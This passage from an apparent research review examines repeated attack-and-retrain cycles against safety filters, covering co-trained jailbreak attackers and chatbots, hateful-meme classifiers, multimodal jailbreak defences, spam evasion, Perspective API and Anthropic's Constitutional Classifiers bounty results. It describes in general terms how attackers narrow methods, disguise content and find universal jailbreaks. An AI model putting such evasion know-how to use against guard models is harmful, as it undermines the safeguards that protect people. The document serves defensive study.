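A retention of 1 means the attacks are as varied as before training. At the end of the three runs, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, so the attacks had lost 37–39% of their original spread. They had also become longer, and longer texts tend to be closer together on this measure. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller, at 28–32%.

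The kinds of attack changed too. Software sorted the successful attacks into seven broad types, and nobody checked the labels by hand. One type grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. It reached 79% in one run, while the other two runs kept a wider mix.

Attack success rose as the variety of attacks fell. Against a frozen copy of the original chatbot, first-attempt success rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%. Against the current chatbot, it rose from about 4% early in training to 40% at the end. The attacker was therefore outpacing the chatbot, but it also received twice as many updates. A different schedule could have produced a lower or flat curve, so the level at which joint training settles depends partly on how much training each side gets.

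Tava's results show that researchers can't tell from the success rate when an attacker has narrowed its repertoire, which matters when interpreting a low plateau. The results don't show that a narrow repertoire causes low attack success. Suppose an attacker starts with three methods, drops two because the third works better, and then faces a guard that has learned to block the third. Success falls close to zero, but the guard may have had little practice against the other two. An all-against-all table would expose any weakness if the researchers had saved an early attacker that still used those two methods. If no attacker in the loop ever used a method, only an outside test can show that the guard is vulnerable to it.

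Short experiments could miss the narrowing. In two of the three runs, variety first rose well above its starting level, and in one it was still slightly above that level after four rounds, when several other studies stopped. Tava had no comparison with a frozen defender, so its results don't show whether training the two models together caused the loss of variety or whether any attacker rewarded only for success would have lost variety in the same way.

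### Attacks from outside the loop

A plateau inside the training loop guarantees little about how well the chatbot resists other attackers. Wen and colleagues tested their co-trained chatbot against five existing attack programs, using a different judge. Success rates ranged from 11.3% to 54.7%, all lower than for the original chatbot. In a harder test with conversations over several turns, an attack counted as successful if any of ten strategies worked, and co-training lowered the success rate only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

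Qi and colleagues also tested their new attacker on chatbots from two earlier co-training projects, including MAGIC, and found that those defences usually failed.

The DARWIN guard became more resistant to held-out attacks. Qi and colleagues excluded whole families of attack from training, then used 30 strategies from those families to disguise 100 harmful requests. The first saved guard let through 54% of the resulting prompts, and the last let through 26%. The last guard let through 38% when the attacker evolved without feedback from the current guard, and 49% when the attacker used a fixed set of strategies. Learning from a changing attacker therefore helped with attacks that neither side had used. Even the 26% was measured on prompts that the researchers had written in advance and could not adapt to the guard's responses.

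## Repeated rounds on memes and other image-text content

The attackers in these co-training projects wrote only text, so the evidence on image-text content comes from two other kinds of system. Researchers have tested meme classifiers, which are abuse classifiers, with single rounds of attack. One project trained a multimodal chatbot, which answers questions about images, against an attacker for three rounds.

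### Swapping the picture or the caption

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook AI (2020) note that the caption "love the way you smell today" is an insult over a picture of a skunk but a compliment over a picture of roses. The skunk picture also becomes harmless if the caption just says that skunks have a particular smell. The researchers had annotators make such harmless counterparts for hateful memes by replacing as little of the picture or caption as possible.

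A classifier that uses only captions has to give the compliment the same label whether it appears with the skunk or the roses, so it gets one of those memes wrong. A classifier that uses only pictures likewise mislabels one of the two skunk memes. Adding separate scores for the caption and the picture can still work for this example. If the skunk and the compliment each score 1, their replacements each score 0, and the threshold is 1.5, only the insulting meme exceeds it. But a skunk is not hateful in itself, so a high score for skunks would cause errors on other memes.

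Hateful and acceptable memes each make up half of the test set, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.7% |
| Caption only | 62.8% |
| Average of separate picture and caption scores | 63.2% |
| Visual BERT, which processes both together | 69.5% |
| Trained human annotators | 84.7% |

Averaging separate image and text scores was barely better than using the text alone. Later models perform nearly as well as people. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.1% on this dataset with a seven-billion-parameter model, though possibly on different test memes.

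The annotators who made the counterparts weren't trying to fool a particular classifier. All the counterparts are also acceptable, so they mainly reveal false positives. People who post abuse instead look for hateful combinations of image and text that the classifier passes.

The competition based on this dataset added one attack step. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the organisers included new harmless counterparts that Visual BERT had misclassified, putting 140 in an extra validation set and others in a new test set of 2,000 memes. This made the test harder, but selecting memes once against one model can't show how a classifier would change over several rounds.

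Collecting memes for further rounds would take a lot of annotators' time. Kiela and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each meme in the final dataset. At that rate, a round of 10,000 memes, about the size of a round in the four-round hate speech study, would take 4,500 hours.

*Labels or Input?* (2025) describes a cheaper source of training data, 2,479 neutral memes generated by replacing the captions of hateful memes and keeping the pictures. Training on these should make a classifier less likely to treat a picture of, say, Muslims as a sign of hate. But each new meme differs from the original only in its caption, so a classifier can distinguish them without combining the caption with the picture.

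### Noise, blurring and one round of hardening

*HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) tested nine simple distortions that a person could apply without knowing how the classifier works. Three changed the text by blurring it, adding black and white dots to it, or hiding the word "LOVE" in tiny letters somewhere in the meme. Five affected the whole image, including a newspaper-print effect and "spread", which swaps pixels at random. The ninth combined the hidden word with dots across the image.

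The researchers applied the nine distortions to test memes from three datasets and ran three classifiers on the results. They then hardened one classifier, UNITER, in two ways. They trained one version to represent a meme and a slightly altered copy similarly, and the other on small changes to the network's internal representation of either the picture or the words. An ensemble averaged the two versions' predictions. None of the nine distortions was used in training, so all were held-out attacks.

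| UNITER | Hateful Memes | HarMeme (Covid-19 and US politics) | MAMI (misogyny) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 on unaltered memes | 63.5 | 78.5 | 85.0 |
| Average loss under distortion | 0.8% | 9.9% | 3.0% |
| Largest loss | 3.3% | 27.7% | 6.8% |
| Average change from hardening, on distorted memes | +2.5% | +0.9% | −2.3% |

The largest loss for any classifier was 28.2%, on HarMeme with strong spread, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of about 10%. Whole-image distortions generally did more damage than changes to the text. But the system extracted each caption from the image with text-recognition software, so noise across the image could also have corrupted the words. The difference in damage therefore doesn't prove that the classifiers depended more on the picture.

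Hardening recovered little of the largest losses. Under strong spread on HarMeme, the ensemble regained about 5% and remained 24% below the original score. On Hateful Memes, it raised scores by more than the distortions had lowered them. The hidden word, for example, lowered UNITER's score by 0.1%, but the ensemble raised it by 6.4%. Most of that gain must come from the ensemble classifying these memes better in general, rather than from resistance to the hidden word.

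On MAMI, the ensemble did worse than the original classifier against every distortion. Aggarwal and colleagues think the dataset's poor image quality may be the reason. They also varied how many altered examples the second version used for each training meme. Up to five were tolerable, but with more, the average score across all distortions steadily declined. They generated these examples during a single training process, so the decline isn't evidence about later rounds, but it shows that more attack data can make a meme classifier worse.

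Newer models seem less sensitive to noise. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) tests InternVL3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on detecting hateful memes with the strong black-and-white dots added. Accuracy fell from 68.3% to 67.8%. The same kind of noise had lowered macro F1 on Hateful Memes by 2.0% to 3.9% for Aggarwal and colleagues' three classifiers.

The paper also describes a system that uses past errors without retraining. It looks up similar memes and adds notes to the prompt on why a model might miss the harm or raise a false alarm. This raised accuracy on unaltered memes to 77.0%. The noise then lowered accuracy by 1.4 points instead of 0.5, but the system was still much more accurate overall. Because the noise was random dots, it doesn't test whether an attacker who knew about the lookup could make it retrieve misleading examples.

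A change of topic can lower a classifier's accuracy far more than noise can. Mei and colleagues found that the model LLaVA was 48.5% accurate on HarMeme when trained on Hateful Memes, compared with 79.1% when trained on HarMeme itself. They argue that frequent retraining is impractical because new memes appear daily and people have to label them. They instead leave the trained model unchanged and classify each new meme by a weighted vote of similar labelled memes. Combined with their own training method, this was 81.9% accurate on HarMeme. A developer could therefore respond to some new attacks by adding labelled examples to a database, though Mei and colleagues tested this on a new topic, not against people trying to defeat the vote.

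### Three rounds against a multimodal chatbot

In *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) alternately trained an attacker and a defender, as the text-only co-training projects did. The defender is a chatbot that learns to refuse harmful requests, not an abuse classifier. Both models started as Qwen2-VL-7B, which accepts images and text.

The attacker received an image and wrote a harmful question to go with it or reworded an existing one. It earned a reward when Llama Guard 3, a guard model, classified the chatbot's answer as unsafe. After training, the attacker wrote a large set of new questions, and the researchers kept those that succeeded in at least half of repeated tries. The chatbot then trained on these and an equal number of ordinary examples, earning a reward when it correctly refused or answered. A program checked this by looking for common refusal phrases.

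The researchers ran three rounds. Before the first, they briefly trained the chatbot on existing examples of harmful requests and refusals. The first four rows below show attack success rates on fixed public collections, and the last two show results on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions about images.

| Test | Original chatbot | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
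| JailBreakV-28k | 19.2% | 12.0% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| FigStep | 33.2% | 15.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| SafeBench | 14.0% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 67.3% | 42.8% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| MMMU, correct answers | 54.1% | 54.0% | 54.4% | 54.0% | 54.2% |
| MMMU, wrongly refused | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Round 1 accounts for 82% to 94% of the improvement over the three rounds, depending on the collection. But on JailBreakV-28k, each later round halved the remaining attack success rate. These later drops look small in percentage points mostly because the rate was already close to zero, and the results don't show where it would settle on a harder test.

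Fixed collections also can't show how the final chatbot would do against a new attacker. Dai and colleagues measured the attacker's progress only against the original, untrained chatbot, where its success rate rose from 33.9% after round 1 to 40.1% and then 55.1%. They didn't report how often each attacker succeeded against the chatbot it trained with, or how often old attackers succeeded against new chatbots. Each round trained the chatbot only on that round's questions, so it would be useful to know whether the chatbot still resisted questions from earlier rounds.

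More training could explain some of the gains in rounds 2 and 3. To measure the value of repetition, the researchers compared the final chatbot with one they describe as having no iteration, but that second chatbot's scores exactly match those of the chatbot after round 1. A fairer comparison would give a chatbot as much total training as the final one, using questions from an unchanging attacker.

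The loop clearly reduced unnecessary refusals. Ordinary training on the existing examples, without stopping early, also cut attack success to 0.6% on JailBreakV-28k and 0.2% on FigStep, but that chatbot refused 20.6% of the MMMU questions. To limit refusals in the loop, the researchers ended a round's training when the refusal rate on harmless validation examples reached 5%. Without this rule, the final chatbot refused 13.3% of the MMMU questions and was no harder to attack on the two collections tested. However, few of these exam questions look harmful, so they are an easy test of false alarms.

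A second stopping rule ended the attacker's training when the variety of its questions had fallen by 10%. Without that rule, the attacker still earned high rewards, but the chatbot learned much less from it, and the final attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench was 37.4% instead of 3.0%. In Tava's experiments, an attacker could become less varied while its success rate rose. This comparison suggests that such narrowing can leave the defender badly prepared.

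### Attacks inside the training process

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, also trained chatbots to refuse, but their method was closer to adversarial training on images. In each epoch (a pass through the training data), one program made small changes to the pixels and another appended an optimised string to the text. The researchers then trained the chatbot to refuse the altered requests and answer ordinary ones. Both programs targeted the current version of the chatbot, but neither was trained.

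Attack success rates for Bunny, a four-billion-parameter chatbot, levelled off after two epochs. After the first, FigStep attacks still succeeded 17% of the time, and four other kinds between 2% and 4%. After the second, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 54.7% after the first epoch to 52.7% after the second and 51.3% after the third. The paper's main results list the near-zero attack rates of the later epochs, but their accuracy figure for Bunny, 54.7%, matches the first epoch.

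After training LLaVA in the same way, the researchers attacked it again with three programs, assuming the attacker knew about the defence. The attacks' success rates fell from 68% to 2%, 98% to 8% and 100% to 8%, with 100 attempts in each case. The researchers did not retrain on the attacks that still worked, so this tested the finished chatbot rather than starting another round.

### Does protecting one input protect the other?

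Lu and colleagues also trained versions of Bunny for one epoch with only one kind of attack. This table shows attack success rates in per cent. The first three rows are text attacks, and the last two are attacks that use the image, such as FigStep, which writes the harmful request inside the picture.

| Test attack | No defence | Trained on pixel attacks only | Trained on text attacks only | Trained on both |
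|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 23 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 7 | 15 | 23 | 8 |
| Template | 46 | 7 | 45 | 2 |
| FigStep | 42 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| Query-relevant image | 15 | 0 | 14 | 2 |

Training on pixel attacks greatly reduced the success of two of the three kinds of text attack. Training only on text attacks lowered FigStep success but didn't help against text attacks at all. Since this training didn't protect the input it was meant for, its results are hard to explain as transfer from one input to the other. The attack program had only ten search steps, which may have been too few to produce useful attacks. The version trained on both kinds of attack used twice as many steps for the pixel attacks but did worse on FigStep than either of the others, so the FigStep figures may also vary a lot between training runs.

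Two existing defences that Lu and colleagues tested for comparison transferred much less. On the chatbot mPLUG-Owl2, adversarial training of the image encoder, the component that first processes the picture, cut FigStep's success rate from 32% to 4%, but success rates for the three text attacks fell by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The other defence, which adds protective text to the prompt, lowered the success rate of logic attacks from 59% to 35% but left FigStep's almost unchanged at 31%.

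Which part of the model is trained could explain the difference. Written requests don't pass through the image encoder, so making the encoder more robust can't directly help with them. Lu and colleagues' own method also changes the language model, which processes both images and text. Some of its protection against text attacks may come from learning to refuse harmful questions, whether or not the image has been altered.

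The closest evidence for abuse classifiers comes from Aggarwal and colleagues' test of a combined distortion, which hides a word and adds noise to the image. One of their hardened classifiers had trained on image changes and text changes, but never both at once. It did worse than the original classifier against the combined distortion on all three datasets. It also failed against the newspaper-print effect, which distorts only the image, so the combination can't be the only reason it failed.

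Protecting both inputs against noise doesn't stop an attacker from choosing the picture and caption. The SecTOW attacker can write new text for a given picture but can't choose a different picture.

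## Evidence from deployed filters

Researchers limited the attackers in all of these experiments, if only by choosing the topic or the number of attempts. Once a filter is deployed, people who send spam or post abuse choose their own methods and can switch at any time, which makes them the most realistic attackers. But operators rarely know how many people attacked the filter or how many got through, so they can't calculate an attack success rate as researchers do after a controlled round.

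### What an operator can count

An operator knows how many posts the filter flagged, but depends largely on user reports to find abuse that the filter passed. Readers who agree with an abusive post are unlikely to report it, and so are those who don't recognise a new code word that disguises the abuse.

| | Before the code word | After the code word |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised abusive posts caught | 8,000 | 6,000 |
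| Disguised abusive posts passed | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Passed posts that users report | 400 | 200 |
| Attack success rate based on reports | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| True attack success rate | 20% | 40% |

The true rate doubles in this invented example, but the operator's figures show an improvement. To avoid this error, the operator can have reviewers label a random sample of the posts that passed the filter. If 4,000 of a million passed posts are abusive, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 40 of them, with a margin of error of about 12. With a sample of this size, the operator can detect that misses have doubled, but not that they have fallen by a tenth.

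The operator may also change its policy. If it bans a new category of insult, posts that would have been acceptable last month now count as misses, even though neither the filter nor the attackers have changed. Reviewers would have to relabel last month's sample under the new policy to compare the two months.

### Spam filters and senders who adapt

Email spam filters have the longest history of repeated attack and revision. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount that early filters worked well until spammers learned to fool them. Developers then changed the filters to catch the spammers' tricks, and spammers found new ones.

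The researchers simulated this contest with a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word in an email. Their spammer gained 20 units for every email that got through and lost one for each word added or replaced, so it made no more than 20 changes to an email. The filter gained one unit for each correct decision and lost one for each spam email it missed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 units for each legitimate email it flagged, depending on the experiment.

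Instead of collecting disguised spam and retraining on it, the researchers had the filter predict the disguises. If A(x) is the email that results when the spammer applies its best disguise to x, the probability of seeing email x′ as spam is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

The filter considers every spam email that the spammer could have turned into the one it received. The table shows results on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails, with a penalty of 10 for each false positive.

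| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter: spam missed | Ordinary filter: legitimate email flagged | Predicting filter: spam missed | Predicting filter: legitimate email flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | 2 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Adding words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Predicting the spammer's disguises almost eliminated the damage from added words and also reduced false positives. Because the spammer rarely sends undisguised spam, an email that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate. But this method requires the filter's operator to know the spammer's options and costs, which no real operator does.

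Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, and the two never reached an equilibrium. The filter's average score alternated between two values from round to round. The spammer added words typical of legitimate email, and once those words were common in spam, the filter stopped counting them as evidence that an email was legitimate. The spammer then dropped them, they became typical of legitimate email again, and the spammer brought them back.

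Each new filter model learned only from the latest round's emails, so the swings are another case of forgetting, and cumulative training might have reduced them. An operator looking only at yearly averages would see a plateau instead of a cycle.

### Gmail's reported gains

To catch disguised text, Google replaced the text vectorizer in Gmail's spam filter with a new one called RETVec (Google, 2023). A vectorizer turns text into numbers for the classifier. Google trained RETVec partly on altered text to make it less sensitive to typos and character tricks. Google reports that the change improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced the false positive rate by 19.4%, and cut the model's use of TPUs, Google's specialised chips, by 83%.

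Google reports only the changes, not the rates before and after. If the share of spam caught rose by 38% of its earlier value, the old filter caught at most 72.5% of whatever spam Google used for the comparison, since a 38% rise from any higher share would exceed 100%. If Google meant 38 percentage points, the old share was at most 62%. If it meant 38% fewer misses, the old filter could have caught 99%, and misses would have fallen from 10 to about 6 per 1,000 spam emails. The false positive figure is similarly incomplete, because a drop of 19.4% could mean 194 fewer wrongly flagged emails or 194 million fewer.

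The comparison also covers only one replacement of one component. It suggests that a better representation of text can increase detection and reduce false positives at the same time, which retraining on attacks often fails to do. But without repeated later measurements, it can't show whether spammers found new methods that reversed some of the improvement.

### Ordinary language change and deliberate evasion

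A filter can get worse even if nobody is trying to fool it, because people adopt new slang and talk about new subjects. Researchers call this concept drift. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for handling drift assume the change doesn't depend on the classifier. That assumption is false when senders evade the filter deliberately, because they change their writing in response to what it catches.

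They also tested how filters handle a change that no attacker caused, by training them on one email collection and testing them on another from a different source. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection. By contrast, an adapting spammer had caused the ordinary filter to miss every spam email. Moving between two small collections only roughly approximates years of language change, but the comparison suggests that deliberate evasion can do far more damage.

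On social platforms, filter evasion is harder to separate from ordinary language change. People may adopt a coded spelling to avoid a filter, to signal that they belong to a group, or because others use it. If a spelling spreads soon after a platform starts blocking the usual one, and mainly on that platform, evasion is the more likely explanation. If it spreads equally on sites with no filter, ordinary language change is more plausible. A spelling can also begin as evasion and become normal usage among people who have never thought about the filter.

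Retraining should keep working for longer on people who use a term out of habit than on those who chose it to evade the filter. Gilmer and colleagues' distinction between fixed and adaptive attackers matters for the same reason.

### Perspective API

Since 2017, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of comments. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times used it in their comment systems. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 research papers that use or study the service.

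In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues, who were outside researchers, showed that people could evade Jigsaw's Perspective API. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) cites their attack as an example of successful evasion. Jigsaw later rebuilt its models, and the version that Lees and colleagues described in 2022 covered 18 languages and used 38 million training records.

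Running the same attacks on both generations would be useful, but Jigsaw retrained its models without letting users select an older version or publishing a full list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues consider the retraining justified because slurs and coded language keep evolving, but they criticise the lack of version records.

The effect of these updates could be large. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of the service to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a fixed collection of texts for testing language models. About 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. That cut the number labelled toxic by 49%, which implies an original total of about 20,000. The texts were identical, so only the classifier had changed. An attack success rate measured before and after the update could therefore have risen without any improvement in the attacks. Determining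 whether the new version corrected false positives or missed more abuse would require human labels for the texts that changed.

Perspective's scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw scaled them using a set in which half the comments were toxic, but on most sites toxic comments are much rarer. Suppose that a score of 0.9 correctly meant a 90% chance of toxicity in the balanced set, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of a site's comments are toxic, the odds become

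9 × (0.02/0.98) ≈ 0.18,

which is a probability of about 16%. More than four-fifths of the comments with that score would be acceptable. An operator who chose a threshold using balanced test data could therefore greatly underestimate how many of the flagged comments are false positives.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective detected hate speech poorly in tests on real-world posts but still did better than academic models. High scores on research datasets are therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on a platform, even before anyone adapts to it.

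Perspective is still running in October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw says demand for standalone tools of this kind has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to study past decisions, but nobody will be able to test new attacks on Perspective after the shutdown.

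### Constitutional Classifiers: the first versions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbots, has published more detailed records of building a filter, paying outsiders to attack it, and rebuilding it. Its Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, and the developers then vary them through translation, paraphrasing and known attack techniques (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

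For the prototype, 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every question on a list of forbidden ones, in this case ten. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded chatbot's, though nine contained answers to more than six. This definition of success is much stricter than the one used in studies of hate speech, where one misclassified post is enough.

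The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed. The developers added more harmless examples, recalibrated the thresholds and used smaller models. On 5,000 real conversations, the rebuilt filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the chatbot's computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, attack success fell from 86% without the filter to 4.4% with it.

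Part of the drop in refusals came from narrowing the rules, which covered all four types of weapon in the prototype but only chemical weapons in the rebuilt filter. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. This is far below the original 44% but more than four times the headline figure.

Outside testing continued, including a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty programme for the first generation produced one universal jailbreak. The prototype's testers found none, so this result presumably comes from a later test.

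### Constitutional Classifiers: the 2026 rebuild

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a previous-generation system with three successors. Testers now had eight questions, and a method counted as "high-risk" if it got the chatbot to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded chatbot would give.

| System | High-risk finds | Test queries | Finds per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused | Relative computation |
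|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The rate of finds changed most with the introduction of the exchange classifier, which reads the chatbot's reply together with the user's request. The older system used separate models for requests and replies, so it could miss harm that was clear only from the two together, much as a meme classifier can when it scores picture and caption separately. The developers used no special training for the exchange classifier, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from reading both together, though the new system also used a larger model to check replies.

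The next two systems mainly reduced the amount of compute needed. In the two-stage system, a small model checks every exchange and sends about 10% to a larger model that uses three times as much compute per check. Together, the two models use about 43% of the compute the larger model would need to check every exchange. The small model can be allowed more false alarms because it passes suspicious exchanges on rather than refusing them.

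The final system replaces the small model with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the chatbot's own internal activations. The chatbot has already computed these, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No tester found a universal jailbreak.

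The rate of finds appears to fall to about a quarter of its original level, but the final system's rate is based on a single find in 198,000 queries. At the last generation's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 finds on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage system's rate, they would produce one or none nearly half the time. The three newer systems together had eight finds in 993,000 queries, less than half the last generation's rate, and a drop that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The redesign therefore probably made the filter harder to beat, but there are too few finds to tell whether progress continued or leveled off after the exchange classifier.

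These calculations treat finds as independent events under equal conditions, but they weren't. The questions and the bounty changed before the two-stage test, and the systems guarded different Claude models. A tester who submits many slight variations of one idea also lowers the number of finds per query without making the filter stronger.

The choice of testers mattered too. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues say that outside experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The low rate in the table therefore reflects one group of testers working under one set of rewards.

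Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, however, the last-generation system refused only 0.073% of queries, so the drop from that system was about 32%, and the final system refused more than the two before it. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all production queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, so the figure isn't strictly a false positive rate.

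### Retraining after a few attacks

*Rapid Response* (2024) assumes that some attacks will get through and aims to block them quickly. Developers take a few observed examples of a new attack, generate many similar ones, and retrain the guard model on them. On the paper's own benchmark, this substantially reduced the success of both the observed kinds of attack and others, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The benchmark supplies the examples, so it doesn't test whether a real operator would notice a new attack, which has to happen before retraining can begin.

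With this aim, the useful measure is how long a filter stays vulnerable. Sethi and colleagues write δ_P for the time and effort attackers need to defeat a filter, and δ_R for the time the operator needs to detect the problem and retrain. If both are measured in days and the two sides simply take turns, the filter is vulnerable for a share of the time equal to

δ_R/(δ_P + δ_R).

Suppose attackers need 30 days to find a new method and the operator needs 10 days to respond. The filter is then vulnerable 25% of the time. Either doubling the attackers' search time to 60 days or halving the response time to five days cuts this to 14%. Attack success would jump with each new method, so it would never settle at a low level, but the harm could still be small if every jump were short.

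Retraining quickly after each attack suits spam and most abuse better than weapons instructions, where a single detailed answer could do lasting harm. It also depends on the operator seeing the attacks. If users don't recognise a code word, the operator may take months to learn of it, however quickly it can retrain.

Making a filter harder to evade can also slow the operator's response to successful attacks. Sethi and colleagues describe a filter that accepts only inputs that closely resemble ordinary traffic. Attackers need longer to get past it, but those who succeed have learned to imitate ordinary traffic so closely that the operator has trouble picking out their messages for retraining. The researchers propose hiding from attackers how much some features matter, so that their imitations remain incomplete and the operator can still detect them.
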